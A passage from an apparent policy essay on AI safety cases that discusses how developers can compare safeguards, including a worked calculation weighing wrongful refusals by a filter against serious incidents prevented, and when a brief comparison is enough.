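A safeguard may reduce one kind of harm and increase another. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI risks range from cyberattacks and weapons to discrimination and loss of trust, and that these may be impossible to add up meaningfully. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

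The developer can avoid some of this difficulty by setting a separate limit for each serious harm, much as French tram engineers treat derailments separately from minor accidents. Among the options that meet every limit, the developer can then discard any that another dominates. This often leaves only a few options, and the developer doesn't have to weigh one harm against another to reach them.

If a choice remains, the developer can calculate the exchange rate at which it would change its mind. Suppose a model receives 100 million harmless requests a year. Filter X wrongly refuses 1,000 in every million and leaves a yearly risk of 3 in 1,000. Filter Y refuses 5,000 in every million and leaves a risk of 2 in 1,000. Y therefore refuses 400,000 more harmless requests a year and prevents an average of 0.001 serious incidents. It is the better choice only if one serious incident is worse than

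400,000 / 0.001 = 400 million wrongful refusals.

Most people would accept this number of refusals if it prevented an attack that would kill thousands, but probably not if it prevented only a minor data breach. They can agree on such cases without agreeing exactly how bad either harm is. Where they disagree, the public can at least see from the calculation what the developer assumed.

### When a short comparison is enough

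The depth of the comparison should depend on how heavily the safety case relies on the safeguard. Samwald and colleagues already apply this principle to testing by requiring companies to examine a safeguard more thoroughly if their case for an acceptable risk depends heavily on it. A cap on requests that takes an afternoon to set up and a minute to remove doesn't need to be compared with five alternatives. The developer could write a paragraph that reports how the cap performed against current practice, names the most obvious alternative and sets a date to check whether the cap still helps.

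Emergencies also justify a short comparison. If a new jailbreak is spreading online, the developer should install the first fix that works and doesn't cause serious problems elsewhere, then test alternatives within, say, 30 days.

An alternative safeguard isn't worth testing if the current one leaves too little risk to remove. If the current safeguard leaves a risk of 0.05 in 1,000 from one threat, even a perfect replacement could reduce the risk by only that much. If another threat still poses a risk of 5 in 1,000, the testers should work on that instead. This reasoning requires a trustworthy estimate of the remaining risk, which weak tests can't provide.

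A full comparison is most valuable when the safeguard would use much of the safety budget, would be hard to reverse, or is the main reason for thinking the model is safe to release. A long contract with a monitoring supplier is both expensive and hard to reverse, and publishing a model's weights is irreversible because nobody can recall them. In such cases the developer should test the strongest alternatives before committing. Even when the comparison is short, the safety case should report whether the model as a whole meets the absolute limit on risk, because many small safeguards can each be sensible and together still leave too much risk.
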